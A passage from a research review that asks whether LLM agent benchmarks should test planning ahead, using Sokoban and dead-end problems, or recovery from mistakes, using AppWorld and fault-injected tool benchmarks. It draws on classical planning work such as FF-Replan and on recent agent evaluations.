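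The lessons themselves may be the problem. Among the versions trained with rewards, those where a model with a plain prompt made the attempts scored at least 50% on Sokoban, while those where the model had lessons in its prompt scored 20.3% or less. The gap between these groups is much smaller on AppWorld. Advice to read a command's specification is useful in almost any AppWorld task, whereas advice about one Sokoban level may not apply to the next. This explanation doesn't depend on irreversibility, but it too is hard to reconcile with the strong early performance on Sokoban if that performance was the student's own.

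*RAGEN* gives further reasons for doubt. Its reinforcement learning runs collapsed on Sokoban, but also on a gambling task where each episode is a single choice, so no early mistake can spoil a later step. In another experiment, a model trained to imitate a search program's solutions solved 74.6% of Sokoban levels, compared with 20.3% for the paper's stabilised form of reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn Sokoban well from moves it did not choose itself. The comparison with Skill-SD is loose, because the search program's solutions were all correct and the training was plain imitation, but it suggests that the quality of the attempts matters a great deal.

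In any case, two environments are too few to show that a disadvantage *grows* with irreversibility, especially when they differ in so many other ways. One difference is how familiar they are to the model. In *RAGEN*, larger models did much better than small ones on the gambling task and WebShop, but only slightly better on Sokoban and Frozen Lake. *RAGEN* suggests this is because grid puzzles overlap little with the text models train on. Unfamiliarity might also make training on Sokoban more fragile in Skill-SD. *RAGEN* can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and irreversibility, because Sokoban and Frozen Lake are both unfamiliar and both contain moves that lose the game. A better experiment would use one puzzle and vary only whether the agent can undo moves.

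### How other papers choose their benchmarks

The pairing of AppWorld and Sokoban has not become standard. Seven later papers compare their training methods with Skill-SD: *ECOS* (2026), *MDSKILL* (2026), *SkillCycle* (2026), *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), *AgentOPSD* (2026), *SKILLC* and *Bidirectional Context Self-Distillation*. All seven use WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Three also test question answering with a search tool.

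Papers in this group tend to describe their benchmarks without arguing for the combination. *Beyond Timestamps* lists the domains that its three benchmarks cover. *PCSD* (2026), which also trains agents by self-distillation, calls ALFWorld and WebShop "widely adopted". That is a practical reason to use them, because researchers can reuse each other's results. *SkillCycle*, *Beyond Timestamps* and *AgentOPSD* all give the same scores for one version of Skill-SD, 73.4% on ALFWorld and 64.0% on WebShop. *SkillCycle* credits its baseline scores to an earlier paper.

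ALFWorld and WebShop, the usual pair, contain little that an agent can't undo. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) notes that ALFWorld has no irreversible actions, so an agent fails only by running out of steps. In WebShop, an agent can leave a product page and search again, and only the purchase, which ends the episode, is final. A method that merely made agents more persistent could therefore do well on both. This is a good argument for including something like Sokoban, where some moves can't be undone.

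A few papers pair an interactive environment with a different kind of test. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents to make more varied attempts and tests them on ALFWorld and Sokoban. Its stated reason for using Sokoban is to see whether the method captures variety in plans as well as in tool use. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs AppWorld with problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Like Sokoban, these problems require long chains of reasoning, but Sokoban has irreversible moves, whereas a model that spots a wrong step in an AIME problem can go back and replace it.

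RetroAgent uses ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and the puzzle game MineSweeper. Zhang and colleagues describe the four tasks as distinct and mention that pushes in Sokoban are irreversible, but they don't explain why the four belong together.

*RAGEN* gives a fuller argument. Its environments differ in whether an episode has one turn or several and in whether actions have random results. The gambling task has one turn and random rewards, Sokoban has several turns and no randomness, and Frozen Lake has several turns and random slips. WebShop adds realistic language.

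PPO, which trains an additional network to estimate future rewards, did better than GRPO on the gambling task and Sokoban, but worse on Frozen Lake and WebShop. A researcher who tested on only one of these environments could easily have recommended the wrong algorithm for some of the others. But the results didn't match the distinction that Skill-SD draws. A bad move has severe consequences in both Sokoban and Frozen Lake, yet PPO did better than GRPO only on Sokoban.

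Other researchers choose environments for what they can measure in them. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether two models, one that sets subgoals and one that carries them out, agreed about the state of the environment. They chose Sokoban and MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world tasks, because both require long sequences of dependent actions and make it easy to check a model's description against the true state. The two models contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed attempts the researchers analysed. The researchers then tested their remedy on other games and on 361 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark.

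Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *MageBench*, set explicit criteria for choosing tasks and rejected app tasks. They argued that an agent looking for a product on a web page may misread the page or the instructions but has little to plan. They chose Sokoban, a football game and a task in which the agent rebuilds a web page. By contrast, the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) classifies AppWorld as a test of both planning and tool use. Both judgements are based on what the tasks seem to require, and neither paper measures how much planning an app task needs.

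## The case that planning ahead needs its own test

The doubt about how much planning an app task requires is part of an older argument in automated planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and other researchers in the field held that language models could not plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) summarises their position as being that the models match patterns and write fluent text but can't reason through a problem that takes many steps.

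On this view, success with feedback can hide an inability to plan. If a program checks each plan and returns the errors, a model may reach a correct plan through repeated guesses. Kambhampati's group recommended this arrangement, which they called LLM-Modulo, for getting useful work out of models that can't plan alone. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's results for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that solved 10–12% of Sokoban problems by itself and about 43% with planning software attached. Anyone who saw only the higher figure would have credited the model with work the software did.

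The case for testing planning separately doesn't depend on the claim that language models can't plan, which is now out of date. Planning researchers had a similar dispute about their own software in 2007.

### How a planner won by ignoring chance

In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition set problems in which an action could have several possible results. A server simulated each problem: the planner sent an action, the server returned the new state, and so on, for up to 30 attempts per problem. Most entrants calculated with the probabilities. The winner ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it worked:

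1. For each action, keep the most likely result and discard the others.
2. Use FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, to find a complete plan in this simplified world.
3. Follow the plan until the server returns a state that the plan did not predict.
4. Make a new plan from that state.

This works well in Blocksworld, where the planner stacks blocks into towers and sometimes drops one onto the table. It then makes a new plan and picks the block up again. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of the 14 problems that involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes.

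A later version keeps every possible result but treats each as a separate action the planner can choose, as if a driver could decide not to get a flat tyre. The table shows how both versions did on four of the other problems.

| Problem | Dead ends? | Original version | Later version | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, can phone for a spare tyre | No | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
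| Drive to a goal, no phone | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky double move | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Stack blocks that can explode | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems make the best comparison because they are so similar. In both, one route has spare tyres at some stops and the other has none. When the driver can phone for a spare, a flat tyre is a setback but never ends the journey, and FF-Replan always arrives. Without the phone, a flat tyre on the route without spares ends the journey, and FF-Replan fails in 23 of 30 attempts while another planner never fails. This comparison is limited evidence, though, because the planners that did reason about probabilities failed every time on the exploding blocks problem.

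Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version of FF-Replan on the problems from the 2006 competition, where it beat the official winner in eight of nine domains. Five of those domains contained dead ends, which should have hurt its performance. The researchers found that many of the 2006 driving problems needed no careful choice of route, and that on some of the others FF-Replan had been lucky not to be stranded by a flat tyre. They concluded that it did well because most competition problems were too easy in this respect, and suggested that future organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which replanning does badly.

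### What a problem needs before foresight pays

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, gave the complaint a name and a definition. A problem is "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that ignores chance will do worse on it than one that takes chance into account. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) puts their conditions in plain language:

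- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths divide, the agent's choice affects which one it ends up on.
- The problem contains a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.

"Not trivially" means the risky action must also have some chance of reaching the goal. If it had none, even a crude planner would avoid it.

In Little and Thiebaux's smallest example, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The climber can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall, or call for help, in which case someone will certainly put the ladder back.

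The original FF-Replan considers only the most likely result of climbing down, a safe landing. In this simplified version of the problem, climbing down takes one action, while calling for help and then using the ladder takes two. FF-Replan picks the shorter plan, so it climbs down and succeeds 60% of the time. In the other 40%, it detects the failure immediately, but no new plan can help. The later version makes the same choice because it plans as if it could choose the safe landing. A planner that compares the probabilities of success before acting gets 0.6 for climbing down and 1 for calling for help, so it calls for help and always gets down.

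One repair is to give each result a penalty of −ln p, where p is its probability, and choose the path with the lowest total. A safe landing then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and a certain result has none, so the planner calls for help. But this method still compares single paths. Suppose a call brings either a neighbour or a firefighter, with equal probability, and each gets the climber down by a different route. Each of those paths has a penalty of −ln 0.5, about 0.69, which is more than 0.51, so the planner chooses to climb and risk a fall even though calling for help always works.

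Looking one step ahead is often enough. Yoon and colleagues tried a method that simulates each possible first action several times, uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions, and takes the first action with the best average result. It did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

Researchers still use these ideas. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) notes that some readers may find its problems without dead ends uninteresting in Little and Thiebaux's sense, and adds problems with dead ends. Replanning can also be wasteful when there are no dead ends. In an example from *POrTAL* (2025), a robot looking for a cup goes straight to the desk, finds nothing and turns back to the kitchen table, which it could have checked on the way.

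The precedent only partly fits LLM agents. FF-Replan plans ahead very well, and its one weakness is that it ignores chance. Sokoban involves no chance, so FF-Replan would lose nothing by ignoring it, and Sokoban isn't interesting by Little and Thiebaux's definition. The worry about LLM agents is closer to the reverse, that they handle surprises well but plan ahead badly. The lesson about dead ends still applies. If a benchmark has no dead ends that a careful agent could avoid, an agent that acts on its first idea and fixes mistakes afterwards can do as well as one that thinks first, provided it has enough steps.

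### A corridor with only one way to go

SokoBench, from January 2026, is an attempt to test planning with no feedback at all. Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. Here is a short one, in the same symbols as before:

```
# # # # # # # #
# P _ X _ _ 0 #
# # # # # # # #
```

The solution is to move right four times. The real corridors run from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, each in four orientations, which makes 80 maps. Every model got the rules and one solved example, and had to write out the whole list of moves in one answer. Each model tried each map eight times. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly.

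The three models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini (the methods description lists GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini). All three did fairly well on short corridors, got worse once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely on the longest corridors. On long corridors they often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. GPT-5-mini had an odd peak near length 50, which Monti and colleagues attributed to memorisation, though they couldn't check this.

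They read the decline as a sign of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". That is hard to accept, because a corridor leaves nothing to plan. It meets none of Little and Thiebaux's conditions because it has one path, no choice and no way to fail. The box can only move towards the target, and it stops there because the corridor ends.

The scoring adds to the problem by requiring an exact number of moves. An agent playing the corridor above could press "right" a hundred times without counting, and the box would reach the target on the fourth press. In SokoBench, even a list of five moves is wrong. A softer score gives credit to a list that stops short, but none to a list that is one move too long. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can count the squares in a row of symbols and write the same word exactly that many times.

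Monti and colleagues say much of this themselves. They blame most of the errors on counting, describe the corridors as a test of counting and keeping track rather than of full Sokoban, and plan to add branches and deadlocks. They also suggest that miscounts compound along the corridor as fatal errors do in a long task, which would make success decline exponentially with length. Compounding may explain part of the decline, but an exponential curve falls fastest at the start, so it can't by itself produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop.

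Their second experiment is the best evidence that planning isn't the difficulty. GPT-5-mini no longer had to solve the corridor. It only had to describe it in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and pass the description to a conventional planner. Accuracy fell more slowly with length, but the overall gain was modest. In 320 runs, only seven errors came from faulty syntax. The other main cause of failure was a well-formed description of the wrong corridor, and in many cases the resulting solution stopped before the box reached the target. The planner had solved the problem it was given, so these can't have been failures of planning. (The other models that Monti and colleagues tried couldn't use the tools reliably enough to take part.)

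SokoBench is more like the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, which told models every step to take, than like Sokoban. Counting reliably over many steps matters for real agents too, but it is a different skill from seeing that a push will make the level unsolvable. The number of moves is a weak guide to how much planning a task needs. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes tasks whose shortest solutions range from 2 to 63 actions. It points out that long plans for moving balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve subgoals that interfere with each other.

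### What current models can plan

For some years, the standard test of planning in language models was PlanBench, by Valmeekam and colleagues. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. PlanBench also introduced a "Mystery" version, which replaces the names of actions and relations with misleading English words to test whether a model can plan from the rules alone. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did badly even on small problems of this kind. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that it scored 34% on a Blocksworld test with ordinary names and 0% on the Mystery version.

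Corrêa and colleagues set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition, gave each model one attempt per task, without tools, and checked every plan with a validation program. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string. The conventional planners, which renaming doesn't affect, had 30 minutes per task.

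| | All 360 tasks | With random names | Sokoban (45 tasks) | Sokoban with random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 15 | 14 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best planner overall | 234 | 234 | 22 | 22 |

A language model with no tools thus solved more tasks than the winners of the planning competition. It had no feedback either, so it can't have succeeded by replanning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random names replaced the familiar ones. In its reasoning, it often still recognised Sokoban and three other domains, so memory may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

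Sokoban remained a relative weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the Sokoban tasks and Scorpion Maidu almost half. Some of these levels have up to 78 boxes, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do in the two-box rooms in Skill-SD. The models did best in domains where the same actions repeat, such as making and serving sandwiches.

On smaller levels, the newest models do well. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested seven models on 225 new Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. In one condition, the model had to write the complete solution in a single answer. In the other, it made up to three moves at a time and then saw the updated board. Separate tests measured whether it could predict the result of one move, and whether it could follow the player's position through 5 to 20 given moves. These are the results for four of the models with the board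 as text:

| | Whole solution at once | With updated boards | Predicts one move | Follows a list of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 66.2% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 8.9% | 32.4% | 81.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 0.4% | 28.7% | 2.9% |

The first two rows are the strongest current support for a separate test. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good when they get updated boards, but Gemini solves 31 more levels than GPT-6.1 without them. A researcher who tested only with feedback would have missed this difference.

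It is less clear that planning explains the difference. GPT-6.1 is also worse at following a list of moves, and a model that loses track of the player will write a bad solution even if it had the right idea. Showing the model an updated board removes that difficulty. The extra turns also give it more chances to reason, which may itself help. So a test without feedback mixes up two abilities, choosing good moves and keeping track of their results. Interactive Sokoban removes most of the need for tracking, but a bad push can still make the puzzle unsolvable. If the aim is to measure foresight, the interactive format used in Skill-SD may be the better choice.

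A model can also score low on Sokoban because it can't work out what a single move does. Four of the five open models hardly did better than chance at predicting the result of one move, even from text. Three of those four could apply the rule 89–98% of the time when told what was on the two squares ahead of the player, but couldn't find those squares on a board. We therefore can't infer anything about planning from their near-zero Sokoban scores. Skill-SD trained a smaller relative of these Qwen models, so part of that model's improvement on Sokoban could also have come from learning to read the board and apply the rules.

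Results in this area go out of date within months. In April 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without tools on sets of very hard mazes and sudokus, and none of them solved any. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% of the mazes and 54% of the sudokus, also without tools. It reached its output limit before giving an answer on 14 of the 50 sudokus, so a higher limit might have raised the score.

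Tools change what a planning score measures. In EvoPlan, the open model gpt-oss-120b proposes plans, and conventional software checks them so that the model can repair the faulty ones. This combination solved every Blocksworld problem with ordinary names and 76.7% of the Mystery ones. The system is useful, but its results don't separate the model's planning from the help it got. If the model can call a full planner, it may have nothing left to plan. The tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used are already in PDDL, so an agent that only forwarded each file to the planner Scorpion Maidu would solve the same 22 Sokoban levels as the planner, seven more than the best language model solved alone. Some agents can also write their own search program. Anyone using Sokoban to test the model's own foresight has to rule this out, or at least report it.

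### Whether a solved level shows looking ahead

Even without tools, a language model might solve a problem by a rule of thumb instead of looking ahead. Corrêa and colleagues saw this in Gemini's reasoning about Blocksworld, where the model often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This method always works but wastes moves. The extra moves can't leave a planner stuck in Blocksworld, and they don't count against the model when any valid plan is accepted.

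The most direct evidence on this question comes from Bush and colleagues, who found plans inside a network trained to play Sokoban. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. An agent's behaviour alone can't establish that it does all three.

The researchers decoded the planned pushes and the player's planned steps with probes, which are very simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. A probe might succeed by computing the answer itself, so the researchers kept the main ones tiny, with 160 parameters, and trained others on the picture of the board alone. The probes with access to the network's activity did far better, so most of the computation must have happened in the network.

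The decoded plans also developed in a way that resembles search. They grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts extending at once. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the network began to do better with extra computing time before a move, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

So learning Sokoban can produce real planning, but an agent that plays it well doesn't necessarily plan. Bush and colleagues studied one type of network, trained on Sokoban for 250 million moves, and a language model may solve the same levels quite differently.

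For language models, the evidence is less direct. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes when it had to answer without reasoning, 92 with a little reasoning and 96 with more. The model evidently relies mostly on reasoning to solve mazes. This is consistent with looking ahead, but a maze has few traps, and reasoning can also help a model read the picture correctly.

A better approach is to choose levels on which rules of thumb fail, unlike the corridors. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) does this with two sets of Sokoban levels. One contains pushes that look harmless but make the level unsolvable, with the damage showing only several moves later. The other offers several legal choices, some of which lead to dead ends. The agent has to act without seeing any real intermediate boards. A third set uses Pacman levels on which going for the nearest food first always loses.

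Yoon and colleagues' advice to competition organisers would also work here. A researcher could write a simple program that always pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target, run it on thousands of generated levels, and keep only the levels where the program gets stuck. The small level with two boxes described earlier would pass this filter, because the obvious first push loses the level. The generator behind Skill-SD's levels has no such step, so some of its 64 test levels may be solvable without any foresight.

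## The case that recovering from mistakes matters most

Levels chosen this way test foresight well, but most of the work people give to agents is different. An agent that has to book a table or trace a refund can't see everything it needs at the start. It has to look things up, try something, read the result and fix any mistakes. If most useful work is like this, skill at using feedback is the larger part of competence, and a test that an agent can fail with a single bad move measures little of that skill.

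FF-Replan showed that repair can work well when no error is fatal. By the compounding formula, repairing nine out of ten errors also raises the chance of success as much as making one-tenth as many errors.

### From ReAct to current agents

LLM agents usually alternate reasoning with tool calls, a design that comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Each piece of reasoning, called a thought, might be a list of subgoals or a note that the last search failed. Thoughts don't change the environment, but they stay in the prompt and can influence later steps.

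Yao and colleagues tested the design with PaLM-540B, a Google model. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, while the best prompt without thoughts succeeded 45% of the time. In WebShop, the rates were 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. These results only weakly support the importance of feedback, because both versions saw the results of their actions and only one could think about them. A third version, which wrote thoughts only about the current state and what remained to be done, reached 53% in ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues say it fell short partly because it did not break the goal into subgoals, which is a kind of planning.

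Their question-answering tests give better evidence about acting, because they compared ReAct with a version that reasoned but couldn't search Wikipedia. ReAct did better at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that combine facts from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. ReAct had more trouble recovering from a bad result than getting feedback. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same step over and over, made up 47% of its failures, and another 23% followed a search that found nothing useful.

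*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the gains come from the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions. It finds that trivial changes to those examples, such as synonyms, could hurt the agent's performance. The ReAct loop is still in use, and in a comparison by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 run as a plain ReAct agent passes 83.9% of AppWorld's normal test set.

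### Learning from interaction alone

Pu and colleagues also showed how much a small model can learn from practice. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using a method they call CANOPY. In each training round, the model attempted each of 90 AppWorld tasks 32 times. It saw no expert solutions and learned only from whether the final state passed every test.

Before training, the model averaged 32.4% on the normal test set and 19.7% on the harder one. After training, with the same limits, it averaged 83.2% and 66.1%. The researchers' public leaderboard submission scored 86.9% and 67.6%, which put it first in February 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which computes pass rates from the leaderboard's files, lists Qwen3-14B at 73.16%, or 428 of 585 tasks, which matches the two leaderboard scores combined.

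Simple retrying doesn't explain the gain. When the untrained model had four fresh attempts at every task, it solved only 58.9% of the normal set at least once.

Pu and colleagues argue that ordinary training wastes the attempts in which an agent goes wrong and then recovers. Many such attempts come from hard tasks, where most attempts fail. GRPO, the method they build on, learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so with all-or-nothing scoring it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

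P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, eight attempts give a mixed group 34% of the time, while 32 attempts do so 81% of the time. Earlier researchers had used small groups, found that the hardest AppWorld tasks harmed training, and left them out. Pu and colleagues kept them. (Skill-SD made only four attempts per task, but its partial credit can still rank one failed attempt above another.)

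Attempts that include a mistake and its repair also tend to be long, and a common way of averaging gives long attempts too little weight. Suppose the agent writes 2,000 tokens in one attempt and 20,000 in another. If training averages within each attempt first, a token in the long attempt counts a tenth as much as one in the short attempt. CANOPY gives every token the same weight. It also sets no limit on how much the agent may write in a single turn, as long as the whole attempt stays within its budget.

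To test these choices, the researchers retrained the model with one setting changed at a time, starting from a version that scored 79.5%. Cutting the group to eight attempts lowered the score by 16.4 points, though it also reduced the total amount of practice. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0 points, and averaging within attempts lowered it by 5.4. Partial credit made the least difference, at 1.8 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

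The results support keeping hard tasks and long attempts. They are less clear evidence about recovery, because Pu and colleagues report no counts of errors and repairs. A long attempt includes much besides repairs, and the trained agent may do well mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. The recipe seems to work outside AppWorld too. With some settings changed, it raised the score of another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software.

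Higher AppWorld scores have appeared since. By August 2026, ASSAY had reached 89.3% on the normal set with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by measuring which written skills helped the agent and hiding the others. Another system, HCL-GP, reached 98.2% on the normal set and 98.3% on the harder one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works on a scenario's related tasks together and debugs its solutions during the test, so its scores aren't comparable with those of agents that take each task separately.

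### Errors that agents could have repaired

A high AppWorld score doesn't show that an agent recovers well, but several benchmarks now test recovery directly, mostly by breaking the agent's tools. The agent didn't cause these failures, but it has to respond much as it would to its own mistake, by noticing the problem, giving up its current approach and finding another.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager et al., 2025) has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question has at least two separate solutions, one that uses a single function and one that combines several simpler functions. When the agent tries its first solution, the benchmark can disable the function and return an instruction to try a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of questions when every function worked and 41.1% when its first solution failed. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%.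 Larger models did better overall but were no more resilient to these failures.

These models easily saw that something was wrong, because the message was explicit, but they had difficulty finding the other route. A disabled function hardly affected Qwen 2.5's score when it had only three functions to choose from. When the models had to search the full collection, more than half of their failures occurred because their searches never returned a function they needed. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

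*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar problem. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent must find by searching. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has 100 turns. In some conditions the benchmark replaces tools the agent needs, though it always leaves at least one working route. A replacement tool may return an error message, return nonsense without warning (a refund status of "tuna", for example), or do a related but different job.

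With no tools blocked, GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks. Its score fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest. All four models in the comparison scored lowest when the broken tools returned nonsense without a warning. In that case they were also more likely to pass the bad values on to other tools.

The models often failed even with no tools blocked. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again. Liu and colleagues call this "irrecoverable drift", but the tools only look things up, so no call could have made the answer unreachable. GPT-5.4 also used only about 23 of its 100 turns on average. The agent could have recovered from these errors but didn't. In 78.0% of cases across the models, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before it made the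 unhelpful call. However, this analysis covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents drift and then recover.

Even this benchmark rewards some planning. An agent can search forwards, for tools that use information it already has, or backwards, for tools that would produce what it needs. Across the models tested, those that searched backwards more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.80). Two of the weaker models made at least 14 forward searches for every backward one.

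Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, added faults to existing benchmarks. Their framework decides in advance whether an episode calls for trying again, switching to another tool or giving up, so that an agent can't look resilient merely because a fault happened to clear. Other calls go wrong at random, up to 40% of the time, with a maximum of five such faults per episode. Of 70 combinations of model and task set, 69 had lower scores with faults, by as much as 46.7 points. These are the results for five of the seven models on 114 customer-service tasks for a shop:

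| Model | Working tools | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.1% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% |

The first three models perform similarly when the tools work, but with faulty tools the largest of them solves more than twice as many tasks as the smallest. A test in which nothing breaks can therefore hide differences in recovery. Constant feedback can likewise hide differences in planning, as in Sokoban, where GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash performed similarly until they had to write out the whole solution.

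An agent can also get better at recovering from faults without getting better at tasks where the tools work. On a larger set of held-out shop tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded 64.3% of the time with working tools and 20.1% with faulty ones. Chen and colleagues gave it notes on alternative tools, on when to retry or stop, and on how often runs had recovered from each kind of error. The notes raised its score with faulty tools to 36.9%. Reinforcement learning without the notes at test time raised it to 26.4%, and the two together raised it to 40.8%. Its score with working tools barely changed, at 63.9%, so the extra successes came from handling faults better.

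An agent may also get to the right answer after a poor repair. In *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026), an agent receives a partly completed plan with one or more errors and must find and fix them. The 10,626 cases cover 14 kinds of error, such as missing arguments and steps in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8% of the easier tasks but scored only 55.2 out of 100 for the quality of its repairs. For GPT-5 nano, the figures were 89.5% and 25.1. The repair score takes off points for unnecessary changes and extra rounds, so a low score often means that the agent was wasteful, not necessarily that it failed.

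Waste matters more when actions have lasting effects. As the double charges in UndoBench showed, a careless repair can make a recoverable error unrecoverable. To repair an error safely, an agent has to consider what a second attempt would do, which takes some of the foresight that proponents of this view play down.

### Agents that write their own planner

Supporters of this view can also argue that tools make a model's own planning skill less important. An agent that can write and run code doesn't have to imagine the results of its moves. It can write a simulator, make its mistakes there while searching for a solution, and then carry out a plan that works.

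Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent of this kind for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the game. Rodionov's agent works as follows:

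1. It writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action.
2. It replays all its past actions in the program and checks that the predicted screens match the real ones exactly.
3. It simplifies the program, replacing special cases with general rules.
4. It searches in the program for a sequence of actions that finishes the level.
5. It carries out the sequence one action at a time, stops if the game differs from the prediction, and corrects the program.

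The last step resembles FF-Replan, except that this agent had to discover the rules. With GPT-5.5, it finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. In July 2026, a later version with GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels and scored 98.97%, using fewer than half as many actions as the human players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, another entry that can plan in a tested program of this kind, at 100.0%. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, so its training data may have included them, and new games might be harder for it.

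The simulator was less important than it looks. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), one version of the agent only had to keep written notes on the rules, though it could still run short scripts. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, that version also finished every level and scored 95.97%. With GPT-5.5, agents that had to maintain a simulator but got no help checking or simplifying it did slightly worse than agents that kept notes. The full method, with checking, came first in every comparison but used up to slightly more than three times as much computation as the notes version.

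A score from such an agent measures how well the whole system learns the rules from a few moves, expresses them accurately and runs a search. It doesn't measure how far ahead the language model could look without the program. In a small Sokoban room, where the prompt gives the rules and a simple search can check every arrangement, the agent would mainly have to copy the level into its program correctly.

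The usual reply to the claim that tools make planning less important is that the agent must still describe the task correctly before its first irreversible step. When the descriptions were wrong in SokoBench's planner experiment, the planner solved the wrong corridors. The two-box level described earlier gives a worse case. Its targets are on a1 and b1, its boxes are on c1 and b2, and the player stands on b3. Suppose the agent's program places both targets one column too far to the right, on b1 and c1. The box on c1 then seems to be on a target already, so the search returns a one-move solution, which is to push the other box up. That push loses the level. The search correctly solved the level it was given, and the agent will see the error on the real board only after making the push.

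Checks can catch some of these errors. Rodionov's checking program also has the agent's code redraw the opening screen, and compares the result with the real screen. A similar check would have revealed the misplaced targets before the first push. But the agent can't use past actions to test a rule it hasn't yet come across. In ARC-AGI-3 it can risk finding out, because if it loses, it can restart the level and use up only some extra actions.

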